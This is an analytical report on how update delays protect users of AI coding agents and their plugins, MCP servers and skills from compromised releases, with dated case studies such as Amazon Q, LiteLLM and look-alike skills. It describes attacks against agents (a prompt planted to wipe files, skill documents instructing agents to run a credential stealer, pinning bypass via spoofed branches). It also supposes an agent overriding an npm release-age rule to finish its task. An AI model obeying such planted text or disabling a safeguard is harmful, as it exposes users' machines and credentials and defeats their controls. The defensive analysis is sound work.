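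On these numbers, going from VS Code's two hours to pnpm's one day adds much more protection than going from Dependabot's three days to the seven that many projects prefer. The extra four days do cover cases such as the November 2025 worm, but a team that finds a week's delay painful loses little protection by choosing three days.

### How far to trust the estimates

If the ten attacks were a random draw from all compromised releases, the seven-day delay's eight successes would give a range of about 49 to 94 percent, using the 95 percent Wilson interval, a standard method for estimating a proportion from few observations. The delay might stop anywhere from about half of all attacks to nearly all of them. Woodruff's estimate of 80 to 90 percent is within that range, but ten cases are too few to support such a narrow estimate.

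The larger counts are less precise than they look, because attackers often publish many malicious versions at once and the registry tends to remove them together. Of the 41 releases in Santos-Grueiro's data, eight come from Nx and nine from the 2021 attack on two packages, coa and rc. When releases are grouped by attack, a one-day delay would have kept out every release in 10 of 12 attacks (Wilson interval 55 to 95 percent), and a seven-day delay would have done so in 11 (65 to 99 percent). The intervals overlap too much to establish from these 12 attacks that a week is better than a day.

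The census has the same weakness, because its 4,229 versions come from only 33 incidents. xergioalex describes an attack on 19 May 2026 in which a hijacked account published 637 malicious versions in 22 minutes. A batch that large can shift the whole curve, depending on whether its advisories appear that evening or three weeks later.

Some evidence suggests that this happened. The census contains 507 versions that pnpm's check would have flagged because the package's earlier releases carried stronger proof of origin. Only 45 percent of these had an advisory within a day, compared with 76 percent overall, and 48 percent had one within a week. Two campaigns accounted for about 70 percent of the 507, so much of the gap may reflect how quickly people wrote up those two.

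A bigger sample wouldn't remove the selection bias, because none of these lists can include undiscovered attacks, which have the longest windows. Suppose an unknown fraction *u* of compromised releases is never discovered. The true share that outlasts a delay of *d* days is then *u* + (1 − *u*) × *S*(*d*), where *S*(*d*) is the share among discovered releases. If one compromise in ten goes undiscovered, the census figure of 17 percent at seven days becomes about 25 percent. No delay can push the true share below *u*.

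The census ended in September, so it also misses recent slow attacks, such as one planted in June 2026 that nobody notices until the following summer. The XZ Utils attack nearly went unnoticed too. insanitybit points out that people caught it because a system ran more slowly than expected, which a more careful attacker might have avoided.

Compromised releases of popular packages also stay available for less time. Security companies check the releases of a package such as chalk, and thousands of developers notice odd behaviour. A small package may have neither safeguard. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a PyPI package that stole Amazon cloud credentials from March 2021 until its discovery in November 2024, by which time people had downloaded it 37,100 times. It was a malicious package, not a compromised release of a trusted one, so it doesn't belong in the estimates of *S*(*d*). But it shows how long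 harmful code can stay available when few people look at it, and a little-known add-on for an AI agent probably gets scrutiny closer to that package's than to chalk's.

Small packages have fewer victims. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* describes a three-month trial in which its detector found 219 malicious PyPI packages, all of which PyPI's maintainers confirmed and removed. The packages had 39,420 downloads in total, about 180 each. *S*(*d*) counts every release equally, regardless of how many machines installed it. If the estimates weighted releases by number of installs, the short windows of popular packages would count for more and waiting would look better.

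How long past compromised releases stayed available also depended on how attackers behaved when hardly anyone delayed updates. insanitybit objects that the evidence cited for waiting lacks a counterfactual, because most targets updated within hours and attackers had good reason to strike at once instead of hiding. If most targets waited a week, attackers could try to stay unnoticed for eight days, for instance with a dormant payload.

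That objection is a good reason not to treat *S*(*d*) as a forecast, but delays do make attacks harder, contrary to what insanitybit suggests. To reach a client that waits a week, a harmful release has to get past a week of automated scans, and the real maintainer may notice a version they never published. Attackers who used stolen passwords for easily noticed theft have rarely gone undetected that long. Some could learn to, but they would have to give up the fast, indiscriminate spread that made attacks like Shai-Hulud so damaging.

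The default delays are too new for the available data to show how much attackers will adapt. The census covers only five months of pnpm's default and less than eleven weeks of Dependabot's, which is too short to detect attackers who have learned to wait. Tanaka and colleagues leave the effectiveness of Dependabot's delay to later studies.

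## How agents and their plugins fetch updates

Most compromised releases are taken down within a day, but that protects the user of an AI agent only if the agent has to wait before installing new releases. New code reaches an agent by several routes. The agent program updates itself, a marketplace supplies its plugins, some of its MCP servers download their newest version at every start, and the agent installs more packages while it works. Each route has its own timing, so a delay on one does not slow the others.

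### Claude Code's release channels

How quickly Claude Code updates depends on how the developer installed it. A copy installed with Anthropic's recommended installer checks for updates when it starts and periodically while it runs. It downloads a new version in the background and switches to it at the next start. By default it follows the "latest" channel, which carries every release as soon as Anthropic ships it. Anthropic's *Advanced setup* also describes a "stable" channel, which is typically about a week behind and skips releases with major regressions.

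| Install route | What starts an update | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's installer | Claude Code, in the background | Latest, unless the user chooses stable |
| Homebrew (a package manager for macOS), as `claude-code` | The user | Stable |
| Homebrew, as `claude-code@latest` | The user | Latest |
| apt, dnf or apk on Linux | The normal system upgrade | Stable, if the user follows Anthropic's instructions |

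Two colleagues could therefore run versions a week apart without either having thought about risk. A week can cover many releases. Claude Code went from version 2.1.158 to 2.1.165 in the first five days of June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026).

If Anthropic notices a compromised release within the week and withdraws it, the stable channel should protect a machine about as well as a seven-day release age. But Anthropic decides when a release becomes stable, and the one-week delay is only typical. An attacker who took over Anthropic's release process could presumably publish a harmful version directly to the stable channel. Anthropic describes no check in the installed program that would detect that the version was only an hour old.

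A copy of Claude Code installed through npm can get a more independent check. Because npm does the download, the developer's own `min-release-age` setting should apply as it does to any other package.

A developer who switches Claude Code from the latest channel to stable for safety can accidentally miss the benefit for the first week. Claude Code prompts the developer to choose between going back to the older stable version and staying on the current one. Staying keeps the newest release on the machine until the stable channel reaches that version.

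Since June 2026, administrators have been able to set a minimum and a maximum version of Claude Code for a whole company. Claude Code does not start outside that range, and automatic updates stop at the maximum. An administrator can enforce a release-age rule by raising the maximum only to versions that have been out for a week, but someone has to keep raising it by hand. The minimum forces machines off a version with a known security hole, but only when the program starts. Anthropic warns that a session left open for weeks keeps running the old version.

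### OpenClaw's delay

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that runs as a background service on its user's machine. According to OpenClaw's *Automatic updates*, its updater is off by default. Once the user turns it on, installations on the stable channel wait for a built-in delay plus an offset, which keeps them from all updating at once. The documentation doesn't give the length of either.

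The beta channel installs a release without the delay, and the dev channel follows the project's newest commits, checking for them every hour. A fourth channel, extended-stable, never installs anything automatically.

The offset limits how many machines install a bad release before somebody withdraws it. If every machine waits *D* hours and the offsets then spread the updates evenly over the next *J* hours, a bad release withdrawn after *w* hours will have reached about (*w* − *D*) / *J* of the machines, for *w* between *D* and *D* + *J*. With a hypothetical delay of 4 hours and offsets of up to 8 hours, a release withdrawn after 6 hours would reach a quarter of the machines. With a 4-hour delay and no offset, it would reach nearly all of them. The machines that update first act as canary users for the rest, though their owners didn't choose that role.

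The delay applies only to automatic updates. Users who leave the automatic updater off and run `openclaw update` themselves get the current release however new it is, so the default setting does not protect people who update by hand soon after a release. Users of the automatic updater can also skip the delay with an "Update now" button. When an automatic update is due, OpenClaw waits up to 15 minutes for the agent to finish its work. An administrator can postpone the update once, by an hour.

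Most stable OpenClaw releases have had some testing before the delay begins. According to OpenClaw's *Release channels*, the maintainers usually ship a build to the beta channel first and later promote the same build, with the same version number, to stable. But they can also publish directly to stable, and an attacker with their npm credentials would almost certainly do so.

OpenClaw also tests a new version before replacing the old one. OpenClaw says its updater starts the new version on copies of the user's configuration, databases and plugins, with chat connections and scheduled jobs switched off, and checks that it reports that it is ready. This catches broken releases. It wouldn't stop a compromised release, which would probably start normally, and whose code would already be running on the machine during the test.

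Once the new version of the main program is running, the updater fetches plugins from npm or from ClawHub, OpenClaw's own marketplace. It normally picks the newest release of each plugin unless the user has pinned a version. OpenClaw could therefore wait for its own release to age and then install a plugin published ten minutes earlier. The updater refuses an npm plugin pinned to an exact version if its content no longer matches the recorded hash.

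### Plugins in Claude Code

After a session starts, Claude Code refreshes every plugin marketplace that has automatic updating turned on and downloads new versions of the plugins the user installed from it. The running session keeps the old versions unless the user runs a reload command, and the next session loads the new ones.

Suppose the developer of the web shop has turned on automatic updating for the marketplace that supplies the database plugin, and an attacker publishes a harmful version at 08:50. The developer starts Claude Code at 09:00 and works with the old version while the new one downloads. At 13:00 the developer opens a second session, which loads the harmful version. Red Hat notes in an August 2026 guide to plugin security that a session-start hook runs before any interaction, so an attacker's command in such a hook would run before the developer typed anything. The four-hour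 delay depends only on when the developer opens the second session, and someone who opens new sessions all day would have almost no delay.

According to Anthropic, automatic updating is on by default for marketplaces that a user adds from claude.ai, its web service, and for its official marketplaces except `knowledge-work-plugins` and `first-party-plugins`. It is off by default for all others. Plugins that a user or their organisation has turned on for a claude.ai account sync separately, whenever that user starts Claude Code while signed in.

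Turning off automatic updates delays an update until the user asks for one, but it doesn't set a minimum release age. A manual update installs the newest version, however recently it was published. A developer who updates third-party plugins on the first Monday of each month would still receive a version published that morning.

Anthropic's instructions for updating plugins include no minimum release age. Its *Claude code docs map*, dated 16 November 2026, lists topics on keeping a marketplace's users up to date, including turning on automatic updates and holding users on one version, but none on delaying updates until a release is old enough. For plugins in the official marketplace, users can apply a minimum age themselves by checking the details screen, which shows when the plugin last changed.

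Each marketplace entry names a source for the plugin's files, and some sources let the owner pin the content more firmly than others. The table is based on Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace*.

| Source in the marketplace entry | What Claude Code fetches | How the owner can fix the content |
|---|---|---|
| Folder inside the marketplace's own repository | The marketplace's current copy | Only by leaving the folder unchanged |
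| Separate git repository | The default branch, unless the entry names a branch, tag or commit | With a full commit hash |
| npm package | The package, at the version or range in the entry if there is one | With an exact version |
| Zip archive | The file at a web address | With a SHA-256 hash |
| Local command | Whatever the command produces, again in each session | No pin available |

When a marketplace entry names only a repository, anyone who reruns the install gets whatever is on the default branch. The marketplace owner can add a commit hash to the entry, but the user can't. Red Hat states that plugin updates have no version pinning and no content hash, which is true of entries that name only a repository but not of all marketplace entries.

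Anthropic's community marketplace offers third-party plugins. Anthropic runs automated checks on them and lists each one at a specific commit hash, so an attacker who takes over a plugin's repository can't reach the marketplace's users until somebody changes the hash in the catalogue.

A company could impose its own delay by running a private marketplace that lists approved plugins by commit hash, and updating each hash only after the new commit has been public for a week. Administrators can restrict which marketplaces their developers may add, which would stop them from avoiding the delay by adding another one. The company would have to record when it first saw each commit, because git's dates are unreliable.

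Measuring a plugin's release age from when its version number first appeared would also be unreliable. If an author sets a version, existing users get an update only when that number changes. But the author can edit the files without changing the number, and new users then get the edited files under the old number. A client that measured age from the first appearance of version 2.3.0 might treat files edited this morning as a month old.

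Users can also bypass marketplaces with the command-line option `--plugin-url`, which loads a plugin archive from a web address for a single session. Anthropic suggests it for trying out a plugin or distributing internal ones. The archive doesn't go through a catalogue, so whoever controls the file decides what runs.

### Plugins that depend on other plugins

A Claude Code plugin can list other plugins it needs, and Claude Code installs them along with it. By default, each dependency follows the newest version available, so it can change even when the plugin the user chose has not.

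Anthropic's *Constrain plugin dependency versions* describes a company where one team maintains `deploy-kit` and another maintains `secrets-vault`, which supplies passwords during a deployment. If `secrets-vault` renames one of its tools, an automatic update brings the change to every engineer and `deploy-kit` breaks. The `deploy-kit` team can prevent this by requiring version `~2.1.0` of `secrets-vault`, which accepts only 2.1.x versions.

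This constraint protects against accidents better than against attackers. An attacker who controls `secrets-vault` would publish the harmful version as 2.1.9, and Claude Code would pick it as the highest version in the range. Only an exact requirement such as `=2.1.0` makes automatic updates skip newer versions. Even then, once the user uninstalls every plugin that imposes the requirement, the dependency goes back to following its marketplace and can move to a new version at the next update.

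Versions here are git tags, which an attacker with access to the repository can move. Claude Code names its stored copy partly after the commit, so the next install after a tag moves gets the new content. This is sensible when a maintainer has corrected a mistake, but it also means that the code installed under `=2.1.0` can change.

Claude Code does not automatically install a plugin's dependency from another marketplace unless the owner of the plugin's own marketplace has allowed it. This prevents a plugin from automatically bringing in code from a marketplace that nobody at the company has looked at.

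Plugins can also depend on Node.js packages, which Claude Code installs into its copy of the plugin. Unless the plugin's author has pinned the package versions, a fresh install of a plugin that hasn't changed for a year can include a package published today.

### Plugins in Cursor

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, manually reviews every update to a plugin in its official marketplace before publishing it, according to a company reply in the forum thread *Plugin Update & Version Management*. Because the review takes time, the marketplace's version sometimes lags behind the author's. In effect, Cursor holds each update back from all marketplace users until a reviewer approves it, with no fixed waiting period.

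Approved updates go out without delay. The editor fetches its list of plugins at startup and whenever its window regains focus, then downloads the latest version of each plugin and deletes the old one. A developer who switches between the editor and a browser triggers this process many times a day. If a harmful update got past the reviewer, it would probably reach the first active users within minutes and most of them within hours.

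Those users would have trouble noticing, because Cursor doesn't show which version of a plugin is installed or whether a newer one exists. To identify the installed version, a developer has to read the commit hash in the name of a folder on disk. *Plugin updates, local overrides, and cursor.directory trust boundary. Documentation gaps*, another forum thread, criticized Cursor's documentation for describing the review but not what happened on the developer's machine afterwards.

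Cursor's other two routes work differently. If a developer adds a plugin by its GitHub address, the plugin stays at the commit that was current that day, even if the developer reinstalls it. Cursor calls this a bug. Until Cursor fixes it, these plugins won't receive any later releases, whether compromised or containing security fixes.

Updates arrive fastest through team marketplaces, which a company fills from its own GitHub repositories. If an administrator turns on automatic refreshing, Cursor rereads a repository at most once every ten minutes. Developers get the changes when they next restart or return to the editor. The forum reply mentions no review on this route, so an attacker who could push to the team's repository might reach every developer in well under an hour.

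### MCP servers and skills

Many MCP servers run on the developer's own machine, and the agent's configuration stores the command that starts them, often `npx` followed by a package name. If the command doesn't include a version, `npx` generally looks for the newest release at each start. A plugin can contain a command like this. Pinning the plugin to a commit hash then keeps the plugin's files the same, but the server still changes with each new npm release.

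Setting `min-release-age` in the user's own npm configuration delays new releases for every server that starts this way. Servers that use `uvx`, the equivalent for Python packages, need a separate setting. Adding an exact version to the command pins the server's package, but its dependencies may still change.

Other servers come as a bundle, a single file that a plugin can include. Anthropic also allows a plugin to give a web address for the bundle instead. The publisher can replace the file at that address without changing the plugin, and no registry would record when this happened.

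A remote MCP server has no release to delay, because it runs on someone else's machine and the agent only sends it requests. Its operator can change what it does between requests. Red Hat notes that such a change happens without a commit, a review or a run of the plugin project's automated tests. A client could detect changes to a server's tool descriptions and hold the new descriptions for a few days. It couldn't do the same with the server's answers, because they are supposed to be different each time.

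A server's answers are themselves a risk, because the model reads them as part of its context and may act on instructions hidden in them. According to Anthropic's documentation, recent versions of Claude Code can also take instructions openly from MCP servers by loading skills from them, and administrators can switch this off for servers other than claude.ai's own connectors.

A skill folder that a user downloads by hand from GitHub contains whatever was on the branch at that moment and stays the same until the user replaces it, so the risk comes when the user makes the copy. The user could apply a minimum release age by choosing a commit that has been public for at least a week, and could also read the file, which is often short enough to read in full.

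### Packages that agents install

Coding agents also install packages as they work. For example, an agent asked to add a chart to a web page may choose a chart library and run `npm install`. Bloom Security, a security company, estimates from data on dozens of organisations that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical machine and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting the packages' own dependencies. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* reports this estimate and adds that usually nobody reviews the package or its maintainer.

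The figures don't show how often agents fetched versions that were only hours or days old, which would be more useful for judging a delay. The blocked downloads at Jurković's company suggest that such requests are common.

Existing release-age rules work better for the packages an agent installs than for the rest of the installation, because the agent uses the same package managers as a person. A delay in the user's own npm configuration covers the agent in every folder, but that file stays on the laptop. If the agent runs in a cloud session, only the project's npm configuration is available there, because it is part of the repository.

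The agent can also override the rule, because command-line options take precedence over npm's configuration files and an agent writes its own commands. A person who sees npm's error message might give up or ask a colleague, but an agent trying to finish its task might find the setting that caused the error, then rerun the command with the delay set to zero or add the package to the project's exclusion list.

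A company whose developers rely heavily on agents benefits more from enforcing a minimum release age through a package proxy than through configuration files. An agent can't turn off a delay that a separate server enforces, as long as the network blocks direct access to the package registries. The proxy covers the agent's npm and PyPI installs, including any MCP servers that start from those registries. It doesn't delay plugins and skills that come straight from GitHub, where agents get much of their new material.

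## Compromised releases that reached users of AI agents

Since July 2025, attackers have published harmful versions of two coding agents, several MCP servers, an OpenClaw plugin, and some libraries and build tools that agent users install. Accounts of the same attack can differ almost fourfold on how long the harmful version was available, and that length of time sometimes determines whether a short delay before updating would have helped.

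### Two coding agents: Amazon Q and Cline

Amazon Q Developer is AWS's coding assistant, available as a VS Code extension. In July 2025 an outsider got a change into the extension's public code repository, and AWS shipped it on 17 July in version 1.84.0. The change added a prompt telling the agent to wipe the user's files and delete their cloud resources. Security researchers alerted AWS on 23 July, and by the next day a clean version, 1.85.0, had replaced the bad one. The extension had close to a million installs, many of which would have updated automatically.

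AWS concluded in its security bulletin that the harmful code never ran because it contained a syntax error. That probably explains why the bad version lasted up to a week, since nobody lost files and so nobody complained. If the prompt had worked, users would probably have reported it on the first day.

Cline is a coding agent available as an editor extension and as a command-line program on npm. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February 2026, someone with a stolen npm token published version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. By 11:23 a.m. the maintainers had published a clean 2.4.0, deprecated 2.3.0 and revoked the token. Rizwan (*Post-mortem*, 2026) puts the exposure window at about eight hours.

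The only change in 2.3.0 was an install script that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate program. Cline found no theft of data, and its editor extensions were unaffected. Rizwan gives no install count, but Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* calls the download count high and the impact low. It credits the first report to Adnan Khan, a security researcher. Khan had privately reported the underlying weakness on 1 January and published it on 9 February after getting no response. Cline then tried to revoke its npm token but deleted the wrong one, so the exposed token worked for another eight days.

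A release-age delay may not protect users if a compromised version is deprecated but not removed. Endor Labs could still download the bad file after Cline had deprecated it. Suppose the file had stayed on npm for another day and a client had a one-day delay. At 3:26 a.m. on 18 February, the compromised version, 2.3.0, would have been old enough to install, but 2.4.0 would not have been until 11:23 a.m. For those eight hours, 2.3.0 would have been the newest version the rule allowed. npm normally passes over a deprecated version if another one fits, so it would probably have stayed on 2.2.3. A simpler updater that always picks the newest version old enough to pass the rule would have installed the bad release a day late.

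### LiteLLM, by way of an MCP server

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program call language models from many providers. On 24 March 2026 attackers uploaded two harmful versions to PyPI, 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 at 10:52. Both were built to steal passwords, keys and cloud credentials. The attackers had earlier compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used in its build process, and obtained the publishing credentials through it.

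An engineer at FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research tools, noticed the attack because the malware had a bug. According to FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack*, the Cursor editor on the engineer's laptop started an MCP server using `uvx` at 10:58, six minutes after the attackers uploaded version 1.82.8. The server needed LiteLLM and set no limit on the version, so `uvx` downloaded the newest one.

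Version 1.82.8 contained a file that ran whenever Python started. The file itself started Python, so it kept triggering itself, and about 11,000 processes soon overwhelmed the machine. The engineer forced a shutdown at 11:09 and then investigated with Claude Code, which at first attributed the problem to its own commands. By 11:40 they had found the malicious file. At 11:58 the engineer confirmed that PyPI was still distributing it and wrote to PyPI's security team.

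An agent's tool server pulled in a compromised LiteLLM release although nobody had changed the server. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* describes the server as mostly deprecated. The engineer's current project was safe because it required a LiteLLM version below 1.77.3, but that limit didn't apply to the server, which Cursor started separately. Reopening Cursor later that day triggered the malware a second time.

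The accounts of the exposure window conflict:

| Account | Time available |
|---|---|
| LiteLLM's maintainers | About 40 minutes |
| FutureSearch's later analysis | 46 minutes |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Snyk, a security company | About 3 hours |

The shorter times in LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* can't be right, because the engineer downloaded the harmful version from PyPI 79 minutes after the first upload. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) is the best source, since PyPI runs the registry. It gives 1 hour 19 minutes from upload to first report, and another 1 hour 12 minutes until PyPI quarantined the package, which stops new installs. Counted from 10:39, the first report came at 11:58, exactly when the engineer confirmed the problem, and the quarantine at about 13:11. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*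 is therefore much closer to PyPI's timeline than the maintainers' update is.

A two-hour delay would have ended at 12:39 for the first version, about half an hour before the quarantine. The shorter figures for how long the attack lasted make that delay look sufficient, and Dreizler's list of ten attacks uses one of them. Replacing it with PyPI's figure raises the share of those attacks that lasted longer than two hours from 70–80 percent to 80–90 percent.

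PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions. FutureSearch's often-quoted figure of 46,996 covers only the first 46 minutes. Neither figure is the number of victims, because a build server may download the same package many times a day and a laptop only once. Corgea (2026) repeats an August estimate of about 434,000 exposed build pipelines in more than 2,500 organisations. That is over three times PyPI's download count, so it probably includes pipelines that could have received the package but didn't.

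PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of all LiteLLM installs were unpinned and took the latest version. FutureSearch found that 88 percent of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend directly on LiteLLM allowed the harmful versions. Of the rest, 209 required an exact safe version and 74 had an upper limit that excluded the harmful ones. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, which pinned its dependencies, were unaffected.

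PyPI recommends setting a delay for the whole machine and gives three days as an example. On the engineer's laptop, a machine-wide setting for `uv` would have made `uvx` choose an older version of LiteLLM, even if no one remembered the old MCP server.

### Build tools and developer kits

Nx is a build tool with no AI agent of its own, so the August 2025 attack on it reached agent users through their work as developers. The malware looked for AI tools such as Claude and Gemini on victims' machines and tried to use them. Strumpflohner (*S1ngularity*) says the harmful versions were available for four hours, while Kurmi (*s1ngularity*, 2025) says just over five.

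Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* has a more detailed timeline, apparently in US Eastern time, since its start matches the 22:32 UTC that others report. The attacker published versions of eight packages between 6:32 p.m. and 8:37 p.m. Someone raised the first public alarm at 8:30 p.m., and npm removed the versions at 10:44 p.m., so the first version was available for 4 hours 12 minutes. According to Schneider's account, npm learned of the attack only at 10:44 p.m., which would explain the longer figures.

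According to Safety's timestamps, even the last harmful version was two hours and seven minutes old when npm acted. A two-hour delay would have let every harmful version through, but only to machines that updated late that evening.

Nx had about 6 million installs a week. Its team hasn't said how many times the harmful versions were installed, but CNCF TAG Security's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak* reports that the malware published stolen data in over 1,400 public GitHub repositories. The bad release could reach users through ordinary npm installs or through Nx's own tools, which sometimes run the newest version of Nx. After the attack, the Nx team made those tools check that the newest version came from its real release process.

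On 8 October 2026, a similar attack hit Tensorlake, a platform for running AI agents in isolated environments. Attackers published a harmful version of its npm development kit, and researchers detected it about 11 minutes later, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026). npm later removed it. The package averages about 12,000 downloads a week, or roughly 13 every 11 minutes, so few people can have installed the harmful version before it was detected. Tensorlake's isolation didn't protect those who did, because the malware ran on the developer's own machine during installation.

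### Harmful updates to MCP servers and plugins

In the cases so far, attackers changed an agent program or a related package. Harmful updates to add-ons that people had already installed for their agents are rarer, and their timing is harder to establish.

The best-known example is postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send email through the Postmark service. Its developer, who had no connection with Postmark, published 15 clean versions. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September 2025, added one line that secretly copied every outgoing email to the developer's own address. Koi Security reported it on 25 September, and the developer then deleted the package. Koi estimated that the package had about 1,500 downloads a week.

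The one-line change lasted eight days. The server continued to work, and a user would have had to inspect the outgoing messages to see the extra recipient. A seven-day delay would have ended on 24 September, one day too early. Deleting the package did not remove the copies already installed, which continued to forward mail.

The MCP server dforge-mcp, distributed on npm, had the shortest window. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* summarises an investigation by the security company CloudSEK. On 9 September 2026 an attacker used the maintainer's account for 105 minutes. The first release, 0.2.20, was broken and couldn't be installed. The second, 0.2.21, worked and remained the latest version for 35 minutes and 38 seconds. A minimum release age of one hour would have been enough to keep automatic updates from installing it.

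The loader in 0.2.21 ran when somebody launched the server, not when they installed it. This makes little difference for an agent that starts its servers with `npx`, because the download and launch happen together, even though many package scanners and cautious developers concentrate on install scripts. The release also carried valid provenance, since the attacker had changed the project's real release process.

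CloudSEK published its report on 20 September, when no public advisory existed for the package. Santos-Grueiro's census relies on such advisories, so it probably misses some harmful releases that people caught quickly.

Two weeks later an attacker compromised an actual agent plugin, MemOS's npm package for OpenClaw. MemOS gives AI agents long-term memory. Zanki (2026), in *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack*, reported the attack for the security company Socket on the morning of 23 September. SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer* dates the harmful releases to early the same day. The attacker released three harmful versions of the plugin (0.1.21, 0.1.23 and 0.1.25) and one of the related Python package.

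The malware ran when OpenClaw's gateway (the background service that runs the agent) started, and again whenever the agent recalled a memory in response to a prompt. It stole credentials and exposed the prompts. Because OpenClaw's updater also refreshes plugins, a user could have received one of the three compromised versions without asking for a plugin update. Socket found them within hours, but it is unclear how long they remained on npm.

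Other MCP servers appear in reports of larger attacks, usually as one line in a list:

- Infosecurity Magazine's *Six npm Packages Read C2 Addresses From Ethereum Wallet* names `@kolbo/mcp` and the agent interface `agentgui` among packages whose publishing accounts attackers had taken over. Sonatype, a software security company, identified them on 10 August 2026.
- TrustedSec's *Shai-Hulud Is Back, and This Time It Ate the Whole Ecosystem* lists two harmful versions each of `mcp-echarts` and `mcp-mermaid`, which draw charts and diagrams.
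- OX Security lists `cmux-agent-mcp` and `nextmove-mcp` in the same wave as the TanStack libraries.

Worms caused the last two groups of compromised releases. A worm steals a developer's publishing credentials and uses them to release harmful versions of everything that developer maintains. It can therefore compromise an MCP server simply because the server's maintainer also writes chart libraries, even if the attackers have no interest in agents.

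### Skills and repositories

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a July 2026 campaign in which an attacker gave harmful skills on GitHub a clean history.

On 2 July the attacker copied the public repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, to an account with a similar name. By 5 July the copied skills, still identical to the originals, were listed on skills.sh, a directory run by Vercel. On 11 July the attacker added a setup document with instructions for agents to download and run a program that stole credentials. The main skill files looked ordinary and directed agents to the setup document only when they needed to install Paperclip.

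Zenity spotted the campaign late on 1 August, and Vercel and GitHub removed the skills and repositories within 12 hours of its report. They had been harmful for 22 days. By then, the directory displayed more than 1.7 million installs across the family, but that figure doesn't count unique users and includes installs from before 11 July.

A seven-day delay would have expired before the campaign ended. It would have protected users even less if the client had counted the days from the listing on 5 July, because the client would then have accepted the skills on 12 July, when the harmful text was one day old.

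The same attacker also published two malicious packages that month on PyPI, a registry that many people scan. Researchers found the first in under two hours and the second within one, whereas much the same credential stealer lasted three weeks in a skills directory. This is the closest these cases come to a controlled comparison. If other skills get as little scrutiny, a delay that works for packages would be much too short for them.

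Attackers can also take over skills that other people wrote. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that the security company AIR found 925 skills in active use that had been hijacked from their original maintainers, reaching 134,000 agents. That is far more than all the other cases in this section combined, but the count doesn't show how many takeovers led to a harmful update or how long any such update lasted.

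A newer campaign, TrojanPony, began in July 2026 and mostly spreads altered copies of well-known skills. ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows* reports that AIR counted 487 infected public repositories on 26 November. Twenty of these belonged to a legitimate developer whose access token the attackers had stolen, so that developer's existing users were exposed too.

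AIR also found a flaw in the way agents pinned plugins. Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot requested a particular commit from git by its hash but didn't check that they had received that commit. On some hosting services, an attacker could create a branch with that hash as its name, put different code in it, and so change a plugin that the marketplace had reviewed and pinned. GitHub rejects such branch names, but Bitbucket and any server a company runs itself allow them.

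Anthropic fixed this in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0, while Copilot had no fix as of September 2026. AIR built working attacks but didn't report any real-world ones. On an unfixed agent, waiting a week before approving each hash in a private marketplace would not have helped, because the attacker could create the misleading branch afterward.

Some harmful code reaches an agent without a release. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) describes an August 2026 worm that infected more than 400 npm packages. The worm also planted a Claude Code session-start hook in the repositories it could write to, on up to 50 branches each. A developer could be infected by starting Claude Code in a repository that the worm had altered using a colleague's stolen token. A package manager's minimum release age doesn't apply in this case because the developer doesn't install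 anything.

### What a delay would have prevented

The table assumes a client that updates as soon as its delay allows. "No" means such a client would have received the harmful version.

| Case | Time available | 2 hours | 1 day | 3 days | 7 days | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q extension | Up to a week | No | No | Unclear | Probably | The failed payload gave no sign of itself |
| Nx | 4 to 5 hours | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | npm removed it the same night |
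| postmark-mcp | About 8 days | No | No | No | No | The alarm came one day after the longest delay ended |
| Cline 2.3.0 | About 8 hours | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Clean version the same morning, if the client skips deprecated versions |
| LiteLLM | 2 hours 32 minutes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | PyPI's quarantine came half an hour after a two-hour delay |
| Paperclip look-alike skills | 22 days | No | No | No | No | Nobody reported the skills for three weeks |
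| dforge-mcp 0.2.21 | Under 36 minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Another version replaced it before any delay ended |
| MemOS plugin | Unclear | Unclear | Probably | Probably | Probably | Socket reported it within hours |

When an updater adds a random offset to the delay, as OpenClaw's does, a bad release may reach only a fraction of machines. Suppose every Cline user had an always-on machine with a 6-hour delay and an offset drawn evenly from 0 to 12 hours. The bad version remained the newest for about 8 hours, so only machines with an offset under 2 hours would have installed it. That is (8 − 6) / 12, or about one in six.

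Those two hours ran from 9:26 to about 11:23 a.m. in California, so machines there that people switch on only for work would also have been at risk. With the offset alone, the bad release would have reached two thirds (8/12) of the machines. Increasing the fixed delay to 8 hours would have protected almost everyone, while increasing the offset to 48 hours would still have left one machine in 24 exposed.

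A one-day delay works well against the attacks that used stolen credentials on npm and PyPI, but poorly against the other three, in which the harmful content was a paragraph of English or one unremarkable line of email code. Three of the seven cases with a usable window (43 percent) lasted more than a day. That is about double the earlier central estimate of one in five for popular packages, but with so few cases the Wilson interval runs from 16 to 75 percent, so the set can't establish that agent software is worse. People also chose these cases for reports because they were unusual, and several aren't strictly agent software.

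Only three of the eight rows are harmful updates to a plugin or MCP server that people already had: postmark-mcp, dforge-mcp and the MemOS plugin. One lasted eight days, one lasted 36 minutes, and it is unclear when the third ended. The Paperclip skills are a similar case, but the attacker owned them from the start.

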